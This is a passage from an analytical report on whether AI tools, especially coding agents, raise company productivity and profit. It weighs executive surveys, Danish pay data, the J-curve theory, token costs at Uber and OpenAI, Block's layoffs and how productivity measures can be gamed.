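| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, November 2025 to January 2026 | Any AI, from chatbots to robots | Sales per employee up 0.29% over three years |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, surveyed in late 2023 and 2024 | Generative AI (chatbots) | None detected on pay or hours |
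| Aldasoro and colleagues | More than 12,000 companies in the EU and US | AI in general | Labour productivity up 4% |
| McElheran and colleagues | Tens of thousands of US factories and manufacturers, 2012 to 2021 | Older, predictive AI | Productivity down at first, faster growth later |

None of the four isolates coding tools. Chen and Stratton did, but they measured finished work and not value added.

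### What executives report

The common claim that nine in ten companies see no effect from AI comes from the executive survey. The exact figure for productivity is 89%. Yotzov and colleagues wrote "over 80%" in the February version of their abstract and revised it in March, so people cite both numbers.

Most respondents were chief executives, finance directors or other senior managers. Recruiters had reached the American and British respondents by telephone, which makes impostors unlikely. Respondents chose one of five answers: AI had raised or lowered sales per employee by more than 5%, raised or lowered it by less than 5%, or made no difference. To calculate an average, the researchers counted changes of more than 5% as 7.5% and smaller changes as 2.5%.

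By that method, the 11% of companies that reported any effect gained about 2.6% on average. The answer bands are too wide to measure small gains. An executive whose company had gained 1% had to choose between "no impact" and an answer that counts as 2.5%. If the other 89% had all gained 1% and answered "no impact", the true average would be about 1.2%, four times the published one. There is no evidence that this happened, but the survey could not have detected it.

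The survey also defines AI use broadly. Its list of technologies included text generation, which 41% of companies used, as well as image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, but not writing code. The survey estimates adoption in the United States at 78%, giving large employers more weight, while a US Census Bureau survey found only 18% of businesses using AI in December 2025. In slides from June 2026, Yotzov and colleagues say that such estimates depend on the question, the date, the firms surveyed and who answers for each firm.

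The British information and communications sector is the survey's closest match to software. Companies there reported the largest gain of any sector, 0.8% over three years, and expected another 2.8% over the next three.

Executives in all sectors expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.3%. Forecasting the effect of AI is surely harder than forecasting sales, and executives' forecasts of their own sales are informative but far from exact. In the survey's past data, a company that forecast ten percentage points more sales growth than another grew about five points more.

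Newer British figures appeared on 5 November in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). Companies on the Bank's panel now put AI's contribution at about 0.5% over three years, according to Heaton (2026), in *Half a per cent in three years*. The same panel's estimate last winter was just under 0.3%. Expectations have risen as well:

| When UK companies answered | Expected gain over the next three years |
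|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | 1.5% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1.9% |
| Reported in November 2026 | about 2.7% (0.9 points a year) |

So far, British executives have raised their forecasts by more than their estimates of what AI has already done.

Economy-wide figures also show little evidence that using AI has raised productivity. British productivity has picked up since early 2024, but the Bank attributes most of this to companies hiring fewer people. The Bank estimates that nearly 20% of the country's economic growth so far in 2026 has come from new AI activity, but Heaton explains that this seems to come mainly from companies that develop and install AI, not from those that use it. Productivity in information and communications has risen, but not above its pre-pandemic averages. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think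 the recent improvement in US productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

Executives sound more enthusiastic about AI when they speak to investors than when they answer surveys. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, where executives have an obvious reason to give AI the credit. They have less reason to do so in the unpaid surveys that central banks run, so the survey answers are probably a better guide to AI's effect on productivity.

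### What Danish pay records show

The Danish research covers 11 occupations where chatbots ought to matter most, including software development (FlowingData, 2025). Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare pay and recorded hours before and after adoption. Their 2025 estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The current abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* puts the limit at 2% two years after adoption.

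The Danish data on pay and hours don't measure output, so they can't prove that chatbots don't raise productivity, though they are often taken as proof. If the bookshop's programmer writes 20% more software for the same salary in the same working week, labour productivity has risen, but the Danish registers would show no change because the whole benefit would have gone to the employer or the customers.

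The lack of effect on pay or hours is harder to dismiss because it also held among intensive users, workers who reported large gains, and occupations with flexible pay, where earnings should follow output more closely. It also held in workplaces that had invested substantially in chatbots. The gains may have been small, or two years may be too short for them to affect pay.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a new version of the work, puts more emphasis on what did change. Most employers in the 11 occupations had started chatbot initiatives, and many workers had taken on new tasks related to AI. Some of the time chatbots save may therefore go into work that didn't exist before. The last survey was in late 2024, so the Danish results cover chatbots but not coding agents.

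### A gain of 4% in Europe

Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't would be misleading, because companies that adopt it tend to be more productive already. Yotzov and colleagues found this in their British data, where adopters also tended to be larger and pay better.

Aldasoro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of AI from that of other company traits, such as good management. They used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a company uses AI but doesn't otherwise affect its productivity. They assigned each EU company the AI adoption rate of similar US companies. A German manufacturer's good management can't raise the adoption rate of its American counterparts, so it shouldn't distort the result. They estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment.

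The method fails if something else raises productivity at the same kinds of company on both sides of the Atlantic. For example, an industry with growing worldwide demand may adopt AI early and also have rising sales per worker. The estimate would then include some of that growth as an effect of AI.

The 4% gain is also in labour productivity, and the researchers attribute it to capital deepening, meaning more capital for each worker. If α is one third, a 12% rise in capital per worker would produce a 4% gain with no improvement in TFP. Workers would produce more because the company had paid for more equipment.

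These results are hard to reconcile with the executive survey. Spreading the 0.29% over the 69% of companies that use AI gives about 0.4% each, a tenth of the European estimate. Executives may be missing most of the effect, or the European method may be including effects that AI didn't cause. The European gains were concentrated in medium and large companies and were larger with investment in software, data and training, so they may also reflect more serious use of AI than the typical executive had in mind.

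### Do the reports of no effect show that AI does not work?

One argument is that AI doesn't raise productivity, because companies have had generative AI for three years and nine in ten report no effect.

Most people at these companies hardly use generative AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that US employees spent an average of 1.8 hours a week on it, about 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If AI doubled their speed during those hours, their total output would rise by 4.5%. If it made them 25% faster, the gain would be about 1.1%, and some of that would be lost before it reached a customer. Light use is enough to explain most of the "no impact" answers, but not a null result among programmers, most of whom use AI every day.

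Adoption is also recent, so some companies would have had little to report even if the tools worked very well. The share of British companies using any AI rose from 61% to 71% during 2025, and OpenAI's Codex was about six months old when the survey began.

The executives' judgement is harder to interpret. They know their sales and headcount, but they have to guess what sales per employee would have been without AI, which nobody has observed. The programmers in METR's first trial got a similar question about their own work badly wrong, but they overestimated AI's effect, so their mistake is no reason to think that executives are underestimating it. An executive who is far from the work might err in either direction.

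The figures can also leave out improvements in quality. Suppose AI-written tests make the bookshop's website crash less often. Customers are better off, but sales per employee don't change unless people buy more books or pay more for them. If every bookshop improves its website at once, customers may get the whole gain because the shops compete with each other. That benefit would be real, but it wouldn't appear in any company's accounts and would be little help to a company that expects AI to raise its own sales.

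Together, these objections refute the argument as stated. The survey is still good evidence against large gains at the typical company by the end of 2025, because a company that had gained 10% would probably have noticed. But it is compatible with a gain of 1%, and with a much larger gain inside an engineering department that employs a tenth of the staff. The objections explain only how a gain could go unreported. Evidence that there is a gain has to come from elsewhere, such as the European estimate or the trials of particular tasks.

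### The productivity J-curve

A useful technology has failed to show up in productivity figures before. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US output per hour then grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, before the boom faded (Frey, 2026, *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*).

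The productivity J-curve is one explanation for such delays. To benefit from a new technology, a company has to redesign its work, retrain people and write supporting software. It pays for all this immediately, but its accounts mostly don't count the results as output. Measured productivity therefore falls before it rises, in a J shape.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce £100,000 of value added a year. For two years, five of them stop serving customers and reorganise the company around AI. Measured value added falls to £95,000 per worker. In the third year the five go back to their old jobs, and the new way of working raises the figure to £108,000. If the accounts had counted the reorganisation as an investment worth the £500,000 of value added given up each year, the figure would have stayed at £100,000 during the first two years.

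In that example the company loses no output, and the dip only reflects a gap in the accounts. But a company can also lose real output because the change disrupts its work. McElheran and colleagues found evidence of disruption in American factories that used AI for jobs such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. The factories were using AI that predates the current generation of chatbots.

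One study used an index of how much AI each factory used. In 2021, factories one standard deviation higher on the index had about 1.3% lower total factor productivity (TFP) than otherwise similar ones. The study's best-known estimate is much larger, and implies that the same increase in AI use lowered TFP by 0.59 log points, or about 45%. This estimate uses an instrumental variable, whether the plant manager named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. It depends on the roughly 3% of factories that adopted AI only because they had the expertise, many of which had little digital data for the AI to use, so it can't be generalized to all factories. A comparison of the same companies in 2012 and 2017 found a loss of about 2%.

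Half-finished goods piled up inside the factories, which may help explain the losses. Older plants also dropped management routines that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary staff and making sure everyone knew the production targets. Dropping these routines accounted for about a third of the older plants' productivity loss. Younger companies and those trying to expand into new markets did better.

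Manufacturers that had adopted AI by 2017 grew faster from 2017 to 2021 in sales, employment and labour productivity. This is the rising part of the J, but the data include only companies still operating in 2021. If AI helped drive some adopters out of business, the recovery looks better than it was. McElheran and colleagues don't estimate how long a typical company takes to get back to where it started.

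Software companies may go through something similar. Pull requests that wait for review after a team adopts agents resemble the half-finished goods in the factories, and new review rules and better automated tests are the kind of reorganisation the theory describes. But the analogy is loose, because a programmer can start using an agent in an afternoon, while a factory that installs AI often has to change its machinery. The study found that AI use led to more industrial robots.

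### What would count against the J-curve

The J-curve theory is a useful explanation only if some results would count against it. It is convenient for anyone who sells AI, because they can use it to present a disappointing result as a sign of future success. People also remember the computer, which did raise productivity after a delay, more readily than the technologies that never did.

The executive survey doesn't show the dip in productivity that the J-curve predicts. If companies were sacrificing output to reorganise, many executives should have reported that AI had lowered sales per employee. About nine in ten reported no change, and the rest reported gains more often than losses. A loss and a gain could cancel out at some companies, but that is unlikely at so many. For the typical company, light use of AI explains the missing gains better than the J-curve does.

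The theory also applies only to companies that invest in reorganisation. A company that bought licences for everyone and changed nothing else has made no hidden investment, so it has no reason to expect a delayed return. Researchers could check this by recording the hours staff spend on training and redesigning their work, then counting the cost of those hours as investment. If productivity still looks poor after that correction, uncounted investment doesn't explain the result, though disruption could still be delaying the benefit.

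If the J-curve explanation is right, companies that adopted early should recover before those that adopted late. The Danish results are weak evidence against this, since early adopters and workplaces with large investments showed no more effect than the others, although pay is an indirect measure and two years is a short period. The American manufacturers that adopted AI between 2012 and 2017 were growing faster by 2021. If coding agents follow a similar timetable, companies that reorganised around them in 2025 should be pulling ahead by the early 2030s at the latest. If they aren't, and the researchers have counted the adopters that failed, the J-curve is the wrong explanation for those companies.

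Each new generation of tools may partly restart the delay by forcing companies to reorganise again, since the tools have changed about once a year. But if every new model restarts the delay, no result could ever count against the theory, and companies whose gains are always delayed are not benefiting in practice.

Frey's rival explanation is that AI creates a bottleneck that computers and the internet largely avoided. He therefore expects productivity growth to stay low and thinks we would be lucky to match even the short computer boom. In 2026 both accounts fit a small average effect, but they differ in what they predict for companies that have finished reorganising. These companies should move clearly ahead of their competitors if the J-curve account is right, but their gains should level off early, however long they wait, if a bottleneck is holding them back. Yotzov and colleagues plan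 to repeat the executive survey every six months, which could help distinguish the two accounts, but only if the results separate companies that changed how they work from those that just bought the software.

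## Profit: when saved engineering time reaches the accounts

Saved engineering time affects a company's profit only if it changes what the company pays or what it sells. A programmer's salary is usually the same whether a feature takes one day or two, so a company that produces more per worker doesn't necessarily earn more.

### From an hour to a payment

A company can turn saved hours into lower costs by employing fewer people, leaving vacancies unfilled or ending contracts with outside programmers. Contracts are usually the quickest to end, because dismissing employees often means severance pay. The hours can also raise revenue if they go into a product that customers buy sooner or in larger numbers. And they can prevent losses, for example if programmers write a test that catches a fault before it takes the bookshop's website offline for a weekend. (Careless use of AI can just as easily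 cause the outage.)

Saved engineering time raises profit only if it leads to a smaller payroll or more sales. Otherwise, profit falls by the price of the tool. If a bookshop's programmer finishes work on its receipts a day early and spends the day tidying old code, the shop pays the same salary and sells the same books. The tidier code may make next year's changes quicker, but the company would still have to use that saved time to reduce payroll or increase sales.

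### A company with $100 million in revenue

Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million a year and a profit of $10 million. It spends $20 million on 100 engineers, at $200,000 each including benefits and taxes, and $70 million on everything else. The engineers spend 30% of their time coding, so coding costs the company $6 million. If AI halves that time, the freed hours are worth $3 million, as much as the company spends on 15 engineers.

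Checking the AI's output uses some of those hours. If it takes an extra 5% of everyone's time, worth $1 million, the engineers have $2 million worth of saved hours left, or ten people's work. The tools cost $500 per engineer per month, which comes to $600,000 a year. So far, that expense is the only change in the accounts, although a manager could report a net gain of $1.4 million.

| $ million a year | Before AI | Staff kept, same sales | Ten leavers not replaced | Staff kept, earlier launch |
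|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 102.0 |
| Engineering payroll | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| AI tools | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Other costs | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| Profit | 10.0 | 9.4 | 11.4 | 10.8 |

The $2 million payroll saving is for a full year. If the ten engineers leave at an even pace during the first year, the company saves only half as much that year and makes a profit of $10.4 million.

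In the last column, the engineers use their freed time to launch a product three months early. The product sells $8 million a year, so the company gains $2 million in sales and spends $600,000 of that on serving the extra customers. The gain comes only once, because after the original launch date the company sells what it would have sold anyway, but it still pays for the tool. The gain also depends on the tool shortening lead time, and there is very little direct evidence so far that such tools do.

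Avoided hiring is harder to see in the accounts. If the company had planned to grow to 110 engineers but stays at 100, its payroll doesn't fall. Profit is $1.4 million higher than it would have been with the same sales and ten more engineers, but a shareholder comparing this year with last year sees only the added cost of AI.

### AI usage bills

Actual bills can differ greatly from $500 a month. AI companies increasingly charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and an agent working through a large project can use millions of tokens.

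Uber encouraged heavy use of AI coding tools with a leaderboard and used up its 2026 budget for them in four months (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*). The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Uber then set a limit of $1,500 per employee per month, with exceptions on request. If every engineer in the invented company spent that much, the bill would be $1.8 million. Profit would fall to $8.2 million if the company kept its staff and sold no more than before. With the earlier launch, profit would be $9.6 million, still less than before the company adopted AI.

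Uber has since brought its costs under some control. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, reports that total AI spending has been stable since April, although weekly agent requests have grown 9.4 times since February. Uber sends small tasks to cheaper models, limits the length of sessions and shows engineers the running cost. With the same model, 1,000 requests cost nearly 34% less than at the April peak. But Uber had used up a year's budget in four months, and at the average pace of those months it would spend three times its budget in 2026.

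Spending on tokens can rise even as their price falls. Rogelberg reports in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (2026) that, by one index, the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

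Some of the usage has no business purpose. Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some of them had agents do research for hours just to climb an internal ranking, according to SemiAnalysis.

The highest figures come from OpenAI, whose heaviest users of agents go through more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). Over 250 working days, that would be about $1.75 million, or the pay of nearly nine engineers in the example. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the company's usage at the prices it charges customers, so OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. A company that pays those prices would need very valuable results to justify this much usage.

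### Competition, demand and accounting rules

Competition may pass even a real saving on to customers. Suppose all the invented company's competitors also manage with fewer engineers. If one of them cuts its prices by 2% and the company has to match it, the company loses about $2 million in revenue, which cancels the saving from ten unfilled jobs.

In September, Uber announced about 3,300 job cuts, a tenth of its workforce. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the savings would go into lower prices, better selection and growth (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Uber’s CEO says cutting 3,300 corporate jobs could help lower the price*). He gave AI some credit for higher productivity but said the cuts were mainly needed to simplify the management structure. Whether Uber's profit rises will depend on how many more rides people take at the lower prices.

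Companies also need buyers for the extra software, and total use of new apps has stayed roughly flat while their number has grown. Software companies may also lose customers who can now build what they used to buy. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from May and June with 1,719 responses, in which 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the software with coding agents. Nobody has measured how much money this involves. Purchased software's share of US investment has grown since 2023, so any loss of customers is still too small to show up in the totals.

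A company can also turn saved engineering hours into profit by building software instead of buying it. Suppose a subscription costs $50,000 a year. Building and testing a replacement takes $30,000 in engineers' time, and hosting and maintaining it costs $20,000 a year. Over three years the company spends $90,000 instead of $150,000. Malo and colleagues also count the expected cost of failures, which could easily use up the $60,000 saving if the software handles something important, such as payroll.

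Accounting rules can delay the effect of a saving on profit. Under US and international rules, companies treat some of the cost of developing software as an asset and spread it over the years they expect to use the software. Suppose the invented company does this with half of its engineers' pay, over five years. When ten engineers leave, it has $2 million more in cash each year. If they had stayed, the first year's expenses would have included $1 million of their pay plus a fifth of the other $1 million. Profit therefore rises by $1.2 million in the first year and reaches the full $2 million increase only in the fifth.

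The same rules can reduce profit even when nobody's pay has changed. Maintenance usually counts as an immediate expense, so if engineers spend their freed time on repairs instead of new features, the company has to report more of their pay as a cost that year.

### Do 95% of AI projects fail?

The most quoted figure on returns comes from MIT's NANDA project. In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. After Fortune (2025) covered the report that August, the claim spread as "95% of AI pilots fail".

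Between January and June 2025, the NANDA researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI initiatives. They asked executives how many pilots they had launched since January 2024, how many were now in use at scale, and whether any had brought a measurable return. The 95% comes from the last row of these results:

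| Share of organisations | General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |

The 95% covers all organisations that did not successfully implement a custom tool, including the 80% that never piloted one. Of those that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded. Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, makes this his main criticism of the headline. The table doesn't support "zero return" either, because an organisation without a custom tool may still have earned a good return from ChatGPT.

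A project counted as a success only if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. One that broke even, or that needed two years to pay off, would not have counted. The description of the methods defines success differently. It requires use beyond the pilot and measurable targets, with returns measured six months after the pilot.

The sample was also very small. If the 5% comes from the interviews, as Wiblin thinks, it represents two or three of 52 organisations. For three, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%. In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), Futuriom objects that Challapally and colleagues never show how they got the 95% figure. Wiblin adds that all four were working on AI agent systems, the kind of product they recommend.

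Wiblin then overstates the case in the other direction by saying that a quarter of custom AI projects quickly turn a profit. That figure represents two or three successes among about ten organisations, and a productivity gain was enough to count as a success.

Two months later, Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective published *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), a 15-minute online survey of business leaders in the United States. About 75% of companies in it reported a positive return, according to Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*. This doesn't really conflict with the earlier figure, because a positive return of any size is much easier to achieve than a marked and sustained effect from a custom tool. But both figures rely on what executives said about projects that many of them had probably approved.

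Neither figure is strong evidence about coding tools. Challapally and colleagues list code generation for repetitive engineering tasks among the uses that succeeded. The savings they found came mostly from spending less on outside firms. Some companies saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts for customer service and document processing. The companies reported these amounts anonymously, so nobody can check them against the companies' accounts.

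### Replacing freelancers with AI

Payment records give better evidence on outside labour. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data on thousands of companies from 2021 to 2025 to compare their spending on freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, with their payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. The data come from Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company that employs Stevens.

More than half of the companies that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later. Stevens used difference-in-differences to compare companies that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT's release with those that had used them little. By late 2025, the heaviest freelance users had cut freelancers' share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the lightest users and raised AI's share by 0.8 points more.

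Stevens calculates that the companies that had relied most on freelancers spent an extra $0.03 on AI for each dollar their freelancer spending fell, although the two changes in share imply about $0.05. For companies that had relied on freelancers somewhat less, the figure was $0.30. Stevens thinks the true figure is between $0.03 and $0.30.

The spending data don't show that AI does a dollar's worth of freelance work for three cents, because some companies may have given the work to employees or stopped doing it. The data also leave out payments to other AI providers and the cost of staff who run the AI. The heaviest users' freelance spending was unusually high in late 2021, before ChatGPT, so part of the fall may be a return to normal. The marketplaces sell writing and design as well as programming, and Stevens doesn't separate them.

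The savings were small compared with these companies' total spending. The share spent on freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share spent on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%, an increase more than five times as large as the fall. Much of the AI spending was surely for purposes other than replacing freelancers, but for the group as a whole, lower freelance bills came nowhere near covering it. A company with costs of $90 million that spent 0.66% of them on freelancers could save at most about $600,000 by ending all freelance work.

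### Slower hiring

Lower payrolls could save much more, but Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at companies that adopted agents. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that AI reduces hiring more than it causes dismissals. Firing people is expensive and removes employees who know the company's code, while a team that hires less shrinks through normal turnover within a few years anyway.

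Federal Reserve economists estimate that employment of US software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. For the invented company, that would mean three fewer engineers after a year, saving $600,000, which equals the tool bill. If the trend continued and the bill did not grow, the saving would be three times the bill by the third year. The estimate leaves out self-employed programmers, so some of the missing employees may be working for themselves.

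Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role when they cut jobs. In one survey, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than money trouble. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies to tick a box on their layoff notices if AI played a part. By late May 2026, only one had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may be reluctant to tick the box, so AI could have played a part in more layoffs than the notices show.

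### What Uber and Block disclose

Companies don't report the return on coding tools separately, so outsiders must infer it from other figures. Uber's research and development spending rose nearly 17% in the first quarter of 2026, to $951 million. This increase doesn't indicate a saving, though Uber might have spent even more without AI. In May its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect the use of coding tools with more useful features for customers. By August, agents accounted for more than 70% of the code changes that Uber's staff submitted, but Uber had still not published a figure for the agents' effect on features or profit.

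Block, the payments company behind Cash App and Square, announced about 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, more than 40% of its staff. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI made smaller teams possible. In May, Block (2026) told shareholders that its engineers were each making over 2.5 times as many changes to live code as in January.

The number of changes per engineer rises automatically when a company has fewer engineers. If Block cut its engineers by 40%, an unchanged total would mean 1.67 times as many changes per person, and the actual total would have risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The engineers who stayed may also have been more productive to begin with.

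Gross profit per employee, which Block also emphasises, has the same problem. It was $1 million in 2025, and Block's targets would raise it to about $2 million in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). With 40% fewer employees and the 19% growth in gross profit that Block forecast in May, the figure would double whatever the reason for the layoffs.

The accounts for the third quarter are more informative. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) gives the figure for product development spending, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) gives the other two. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

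| Block, third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Change on a year earlier | Change in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $3.23 billion | +22% | about +$580 million |
| Product development spending | $636 million | −11% | about −$80 million |
| Adjusted operating income | $923 million | +92% | about +$440 million |

Adjusted operating income is profit from running the business, excluding items such as restructuring costs. Even if AI accounts for the whole fall in product development spending, that fall equals less than a fifth of the increase in this profit. 24/7 Wall St. credits almost all of the increase to Cash App's lending, which grew 40%. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, also point to Cash App and to steady consumer spending. 商傳媒 sees the results as a sign that AI is filling the gap left by the layoffs, but growth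 in lending could produce the same results.

The layoffs also cost Block about $495 million in restructuring expenses, or more than $120,000 for each person who left. Savings of $80 million a quarter in product development would take more than six quarters to cover that, though savings in other departments should shorten the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI was the real reason for the layoffs, because Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune that the cuts were not about bloat. The accounts show that Block could lose two fifths of its staff and keep growing for at least a few quarters, but they can't show who is right, because an overstaffed company might have managed that without AI.

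## Choosing measures and study designs

Uber and Block have published figures on code changes, but these don't show whether customers get new features sooner. To find out, a company needs to measure the whole time customers wait for a feature and compare teams that are similar except for their tools.

### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it records | How AI distorts it | How people can game it |
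|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Volume of text | AI often writes more lines for the same job | Keep every line the tool produces |
| Commits | Sets of changes saved | Agents can commit often and automatically | Commit after every small edit |
| Pull requests | Changes sent for review | Drafts become cheap and their size shifts | Split one change into several |
| Closed issues | Requests marked as done | Agents clear many trivial requests | Open issues for trivial work, or close them early |
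| Finished projects | Whole features delivered | Teams put more into each feature | Call half a feature a project |
| Lead time | How long users wait | People may build a draft before the official start | Start the clock late, or pick small features |
| Actual time against estimate | Speed relative to expectations | People who expect to use AI promise less time | Pad the estimates |

The measures at the top are the easiest to collect and the least connected to delivery. Pull requests used to be a tolerable guide to a team's pace because engineers tend to make them in a consistent way. In *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?*, Shore (2026), a former vice-president of engineering, argues that AI ends this consistency by producing code faster than engineers can keep up with. Shore also cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The resulting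 advice is to test ways of working, never individual people, and to stop measuring when the test ends.

The company that set out to double its merged pull requests offers a test of Goodhart's law. In a study by He and colleagues, the extra pull requests were larger than earlier ones, and more of them were features and bug fixes and fewer were routine changes. So people don't seem to have reached the target just by splitting their work. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. Size is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because wordier AI code would make pull requests larger even if each one did less. A count of pull requests also leaves out the extra work for reviewers.

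Closed issues and finished projects are closer to what customers want, but there are fewer of them and they vary greatly in size. Lead time is the right measure of delivery time, provided everyone starts and stops the clock at the same points. The wait for the bookshop's receipts ranged from 14 to 36 days depending on when the clock started, and stopping it at the merge would leave only 6. Researchers use similar names for measures with different start and end points. Flournoy, Lee and Wu (2025), in *No Silver Bullets*, define cycle time as the time from opening a ticket (another word for an issue) to closing it. He et al. define it as the time from the first commit until the pull request is merged or closed, and equate it with DORA's lead time, although DORA's clock stops later.

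Unfinished work complicates whichever time measure a team uses. An open ticket has no cycle time yet, so a team that finishes its easy tickets and abandons the hard ones will look fast. Flournoy and colleagues adjusted for the share of tickets still open when their data ended.

### Why published results do not add up

Researchers have also chosen very different measures. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers and industry reports on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it. The typical paper used about five. Because so many papers measure time in some form, two papers are more likely to have a measure in common than if each had picked five of the 187 at random, which would give them about a one in eight chance.

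Wittig and colleagues used SPACE, a 2021 framework, to find studies that bear on productivity without using the word. SPACE divides developers' productivity into satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. This added 18 papers to the 27 that studied productivity by name. Those 27 concentrated on time and output, and none used aspects of well-being such as stress or fatigue as a measure of productivity.

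Two papers can also use the same name for different measures. Some researchers timed tasks, while others asked people to estimate a percentage or to agree or disagree that they worked faster. Someone who disagrees might have noticed no change or slowed down. Wittig and colleagues conclude that readers can usually compare such results only by direction, faster or slower, and not by size. Results differ even in direction for the time a pull request waits for review or approval. One study found a significant increase, one a significant decrease, and one no significant change.

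Results based on people's perceptions favoured AI more often (71%) than results based on objective measures (54.5%). The review's statistical tests of this gap are exploratory, because many results come from the same papers, and the two groups often measured different outcomes. The percentages also don't measure the size of an effect, since a 2% gain counts the same as a 50% gain.

Results are also hard to compare because most papers discuss few of the background conditions that may have affected them, such as the programmers' experience or the difficulty of the task. The 27 papers linked their results to 44 such conditions, but 21 of these came from METR's first trial alone, and the median paper discussed one. When two results differ, a reader often can't tell whether the tools, the people or the tasks caused the difference.

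The same survey can make a tool look like a success or a disappointment, depending on which question a manager cites. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about Copilot. Some 86% were satisfied with it, yet about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.34, and nearly 400 people were very satisfied although they reported saving no more than half an hour a week.

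### Shore's comparison with estimates

A company can avoid the problem of unequal tasks by comparing the time each task took with the team's estimate for it. *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026) describes a method, inspired by METR's first trial, that divides the actual time by the estimate. If a team used to need three times its estimate and now needs one and a half times, it has become twice as fast, as long as it still estimates in the same way.

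It may well not. A programmer who expects AI to help might estimate five hours for a job that would once have been a ten-hour estimate. If the job then takes ten hours, the ratio has doubled although the programmer is no slower. Shore's procedure deals with this by collecting the estimate early:

1. Define one way of working with AI and one without it, and let people practise both. Any other improvement, such as closer contact between programmers and business experts, goes into both.
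2. Estimate each task before anyone knows whether AI will be allowed.
3. Decide at random whether to do the task with AI.
4. Do the work and record the actual time. Tasks with and without AI alternate over the same weeks, so a holiday or a reorganisation affects both.
5. Divide actual time by estimated time, and compare each person's or team's ratios with AI to the same person's or team's ratios without it.

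If the bookshop's tasks typically take 2.0 times their estimates without AI and 1.5 times with it, AI has cut the time by 25%. The comparison should use medians or logarithms, because a few tasks that take eight or ten times their estimates can dominate an ordinary average.

Padding estimates does little harm here, because the estimates are made before anyone knows which tasks will get AI. It would do a lot of harm in a simple before-and-after comparison, where a team could appear to speed up just by raising its estimates.

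The method assumes that people stop when the work is done, but Shore's own example gives reason to doubt this. Of 112 tasks from the development of the video game Star Citizen, about one in six took exactly as long as planned and hardly any took less. Shore recognises this as a sign of work expanding to fill the estimated time. If AI finishes a job early and the programmer polishes it until that time runs out, the time saved won't appear in the records.

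People must also be willing to do some tasks without AI, and their reluctance to do so undermined METR's second trial. Shore suggests that companies may prefer to compare heavy use of expensive AI with light use of cheap AI. More people would probably accept that, but the comparison would not measure the effect of AI as a whole.

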